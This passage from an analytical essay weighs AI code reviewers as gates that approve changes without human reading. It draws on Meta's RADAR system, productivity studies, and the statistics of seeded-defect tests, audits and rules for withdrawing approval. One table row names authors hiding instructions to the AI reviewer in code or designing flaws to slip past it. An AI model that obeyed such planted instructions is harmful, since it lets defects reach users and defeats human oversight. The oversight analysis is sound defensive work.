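| 1% of changes defective | 50 | 37 | 13 | 530 |
| 4% of changes defective | 200 | 149 | 51 | 130 |
| AI recall 30% | 140 | 97 | 43 | 160 |
| AI recall 70% | 60 | 49 | 11 | 630 |
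| Human recall 20% | 100 | 92 | 8 | 830 |
| Human recall 60% | 100 | 55 | 45 | 150 |
| Correlation 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 170 |
| Correlation 0.6 | 100 | 89 | 11 | 630 |
| People find half as many of the AI's misses | 100 | 87 | 13 | 530 |

Human recall, correlation and reliance all affect the decision by changing the share of the AI's misses that people find in normal work, which is 25% in the original case. The three-arm test described earlier measures this share directly, which is safer than multiplying three uncertain estimates.

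The prevalence of serious defects can change the decision most because it varies so much between kinds of change. If only 0.1% of a group of changes contained a serious defect, people would spend about 5,300 hours reading for each extra defect they caught. The organisation can also partly control prevalence by choosing which changes a role covers.

### What a filter should select

A useful filter needs an estimate of risk that is separate from the AI's defect reports. If people read only the changes in which the AI reports a defect, and no change has more than one serious defect, the 100 serious defects that the AI misses are all in changes nobody reads. As many then escape as with a gate.

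*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. One example target for the model is to catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes.

Suppose a score did equally well at predicting the serious defects in the 10,000-change case. The riskiest 1,000 changes would contain 120 of the 200 defects, and the other 9,000 would contain 80. The AI reviewer still reads every change and misses half the defects in each group. People who read only the riskiest 1,000 would find about 15 of the 60 defects it missed there, at 44 hours of reading per defect found. Reading the other 9,000 would find about ten more, at roughly 590 hours per defect.

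With this filter, about 85 defects escape, compared with 75 when people read everything and 100 when they read nothing. A tenth of the reading therefore provides 60% of the benefit of reading everything. The organisation could use some of the time it saves to read the risky changes more slowly.

The calculation assumes that people and the AI are equally good at finding defects in both groups, which the organisation would have to check. It also covers only accidental defects. An author who wants to get a flaw past review has good reason to put it in a change that looks routine, so people should also read a random sample of low-scoring changes.

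### Whether people can still read everything

If each developer reviewed for 2.6 hours a week, the median at Google, reading 10,000 changes a month would take about 590 developers. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey reported spending six to ten hours a week on reviews. The two medians are not directly comparable, because the survey's respondents were recruited from people who had recently commented on a change, and they estimated their own hours.

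The volume of code is growing. According to Adams and colleagues, changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, and the average human-approved change had 106% more lines. Together, these increases imply about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied about 700,000 workers at 718 firms and estimated the effects of AI tools by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. In the August version of the paper, coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. Completed work items did not increase significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) also found that gains shrank between coding and finished software.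 Among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, AI tools raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a November update of Chen and Stratton's paper that covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Pull requests rose 35.7%, and the time from submission to approval rose 56.1%. About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

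Woodruff had expected reviewers to approve changes without reading them properly, and takes these results as evidence that the typical firm reads more closely instead. But the update's other figures suggest that effort per line stayed about the same, since review labour rose 43.4% while lines of code rose 44%. That is still reassuring, because it means firms moved enough people into reviewing to keep up. However, a steady number of bug reports doesn't show that reviewers kept catching the same share of defects, and Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on production incidents. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may also be more disciplined than most.

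AI review has not clearly relieved the pressure on reviewers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. The survey therefore can't show how AI users would have coped without it.

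*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. According to Newman and colleagues' summary, the amount of code to review rose accordingly, and AI review largely replaced human review.

The case for allowing this is that human review may otherwise be too cursory to catch much. Of the developers who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. If haste lowered human recall to 20% in the 10,000-change case, people would add only eight catches a month to the AI's. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to speed up review. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace,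 and 341% if review speeds up as much as coding.

If no person reads a change, and the author model and the AI reviewer share a misconception, the error may go unnoticed until it affects users. People who stop reading changes also gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge them. In the November data, someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that developers want AI to flag high-risk changes but do not want it to merge code by itself or take final accountability.

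The volume of changes is a good reason for people to read fewer of them, but not for leaving the dangerous ones unread. Teams can also reduce the load without letting an AI approve changes. From a list of measures other than AI review, 27% of Newman and colleagues' respondents put self-review by the author before submission among their two most helpful, and 26% chose better explanations of what a change is for. These are opinions, and the survey did not measure whether either practice reduced escaped defects.

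### Meta's gate

Meta's RADAR system already approves some changes without human review. By the time Adams and colleagues reported on it in May 2026, it had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720.

The rules depend on who or what wrote the change. Meta's coding agent works from reusable sets of instructions, called runbooks, for jobs such as removing dead code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes over the past 60 days caused no production incidents and had few reverts or human rejections. A new change must then fall within the safest 20% by risk score, or the safest 50% if the runbook has a strong record. An AI reviewer must also classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

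Approved changes from automated sources wait for a set period in which a person can still reject them. Daily caps stop any one runbook from overloading the system. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes are eligible for automated approval. Some of these can merge at once and get a human review afterwards, while those that meet stricter criteria need no human review.

Changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. These figures reflect the whole system more than its AI reviewer. Meta selected changes that looked safe, using a score built mainly to predict incidents, so we would expect a low incident rate even if the AI reviewer contributed little. In the filter example, the 9,000 lower-risk changes have about a thirteenth of the defect rate of the riskiest 1,000 before anyone reviews them.

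Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. A fairer test would randomly send half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare later incidents in the two halves. It would need to be large, because incidents in this group are rare.

Meta also relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The paper concludes that this did not reduce safety, but it gives only overall revert and incident rates, not separate ones for before and after. The overall rates might not show any added risk from the second 25%.

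### What a test without misses can prove

An organisation that wants to use an AI reviewer as a gate may claim that it misses less than 1% of some type of defect. A perfect score on a small test can't support that. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* independent seeded defects is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *m* is roughly 3/*n*, which gives a simple rule:

highest plausible miss rate, at 95% confidence = 3 ÷ number of seeded defects, if the reviewer misses none

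If a reviewer catches all 30 defects in a test, the result supports a claim that its miss rate is under about 10%. Catching all 300 in a larger test supports a claim of under 1%. Each limit is 3 divided by the number of defects. A single miss raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the test then needs about 475 defects to support the 1% claim.

The test also often fails good reviewers. One that misses only 0.5% of defects has a 22% chance of catching all 300. An organisation should therefore decide before testing how many defects to include and how many misses to allow. If it keeps improving the reviewer's instructions and repeating the test on the same 300 defects, an eventual perfect score proves very little.

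The rule applies only to defects like those in the test, so a perfect score on missing permission checks does not show how well the reviewer catches encryption errors. The test defects must also be independent. Suppose the 300 defects are ten variants each of 30 basic mistakes, and the reviewer catches either all the variants of a mistake or none. The test is then equivalent to one with 30 independent defects, and the limit is about 10%.

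Current reviewers are nowhere near 1% on bugs in general. Claude Opus 5 missed 36% of the bugs that had escaped human reviewers in CRBugBench. So low a miss rate may be achievable for a narrow type of defect, but many gates won't need it:

highest acceptable miss rate = acceptable escapes ÷ (number of changes × prevalence)

If an organisation can accept one serious defect escaping review in every 10,000 changes, the AI reviewer may miss up to 0.5% of serious defects when 2% of changes contain one, or up to 10% when 0.1% do. Showing that the reviewer meets the 0.5% limit takes about 600 seeded defects without a miss, and the 10% limit takes about 30. To use the 10% limit, however, the organisation also has to show that no more than 0.1% of changes contain a serious defect. By the same rule, that takes about 3,000 randomly chosen changes with no serious defect, checked by reviewers who would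 have found any that were there.

The rule also helps in judging a clean record such as the one Meta requires. Sixty days without an incident shows an incident rate below about 0.5% for a runbook that merges ten changes a day, and below about 0.0025% for one that merges 2,000 a day, provided the changes are independent and any incidents have had time to appear.

### Checking an approved reviewer

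A reviewer that passed its test can get worse afterwards, or the code it reviews can change. No single check would reveal every failure, so a gate needs several.

**Seeded defects.** Testers can copy real changes, plant defects in the copies and run them through the deployed AI reviewer in a repository that cannot release code. To test human reviewers too, they must put some copies in the normal review queue, block those copies from merging and record every seed. The seeds can become outdated, and the AI reviewer may behave differently in the test repository because the usual history is missing. Small monthly samples also make a decline slow to detect. A reviewer with 50% recall that sees 50 seeds a month will usually find between 18 and 32. If its recall dropped to 40%, it would find fewer than 18 in only about one month in four. Combining several months gives a clearer result but delays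 the warning.

**Random audits.** People can also read a random sample of the changes the AI approved. Of these checks, only this one can find defects that nobody thought to plant or happened to notice, but it depends on the auditors' recall. In the 10,000-change case, an AI gate would let through 100 defects, about 1% of the changes it approves. A sample of 300 approved changes would contain about three of these defects. Auditors who find 25% of the defects the AI misses would find none in the sample almost half the time.

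Auditors therefore need more time than everyday reviewers get, and they need seeded defects in their sample to measure their recall. Suppose they read 600 approved changes, find three serious defects, and catch half of the seeded ones. The estimated defect rate is 3 ÷ (600 × 0.5), or 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 3%. The true rate could be even higher if real defects are harder to find than seeded ones.

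When a serious defect turns up in use, someone should trace it to the change that introduced it and look at the review. The AI reviewer may not have reported the defect, the author may have dismissed the report, or perhaps the change should never have been eligible for automatic approval. Each requires a different repair. Tracing also supplies realistic defects to seed in later tests of the reviewer. But it starts only after a defect has reached use and covers only defects that somebody noticed, so a quarter with no known serious defects is weak evidence that the approval gate works.

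**Retesting after updates.** After a model change, the complete test has to be rerun before the new version starts approving code changes. If an update lowered AI recall from 50% to 30% in the 10,000-change case, the gate would let through another 40 defects a month, and tracing might not reveal the problem for several months. A short fixed test should also run every day in case the vendor updates the model without notice. The complete test needs some new defects each time it is run. The reviewer also needs retesting after an update to the coding agent, because the new agent may make mistakes that the reviewer is worse at finding.

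### When to withdraw approval

The organisation should decide in advance what will end or suspend automatic approval, since stopping it will be inconvenient when the time comes. These rules would be a reasonable start:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The AI reviewer's model, instructions or tools change | It acts only as an adviser until it passes the complete test again |
| The coding agent's model changes | People read its changes until the AI reviewer passes a test on the new agent's mistakes |
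| A serious defect escapes through the gate | Automatic approval stops for that kind of change until someone has traced the cause and the AI reviewer finds new examples of the defect |
| Recall on seeded defects, or the defect rate in audits, crosses the agreed limit | The AI reviewer goes back to being an adviser |
| Audits or seeded tests fall behind schedule | Automatic approval stops until they catch up |
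| Someone hides instructions to the AI reviewer in code, or designs a flaw to get past it | Automatic approval stops everywhere, and people reread that author's recent changes |

Meta has rules of this kind. It can pause automatic approval for a use that causes incidents, and it permanently blocks some runbooks.

Withdrawing the reviewer's permission to approve changes is useful only if people can take over. In the 10,000-change case, they would have 6,700 hours of reading a month, in code they may have stopped following. An organisation without that capacity should decide beforehand which changes will wait. Otherwise, it will be under pressure to let a reviewer it no longer trusts keep approving them.
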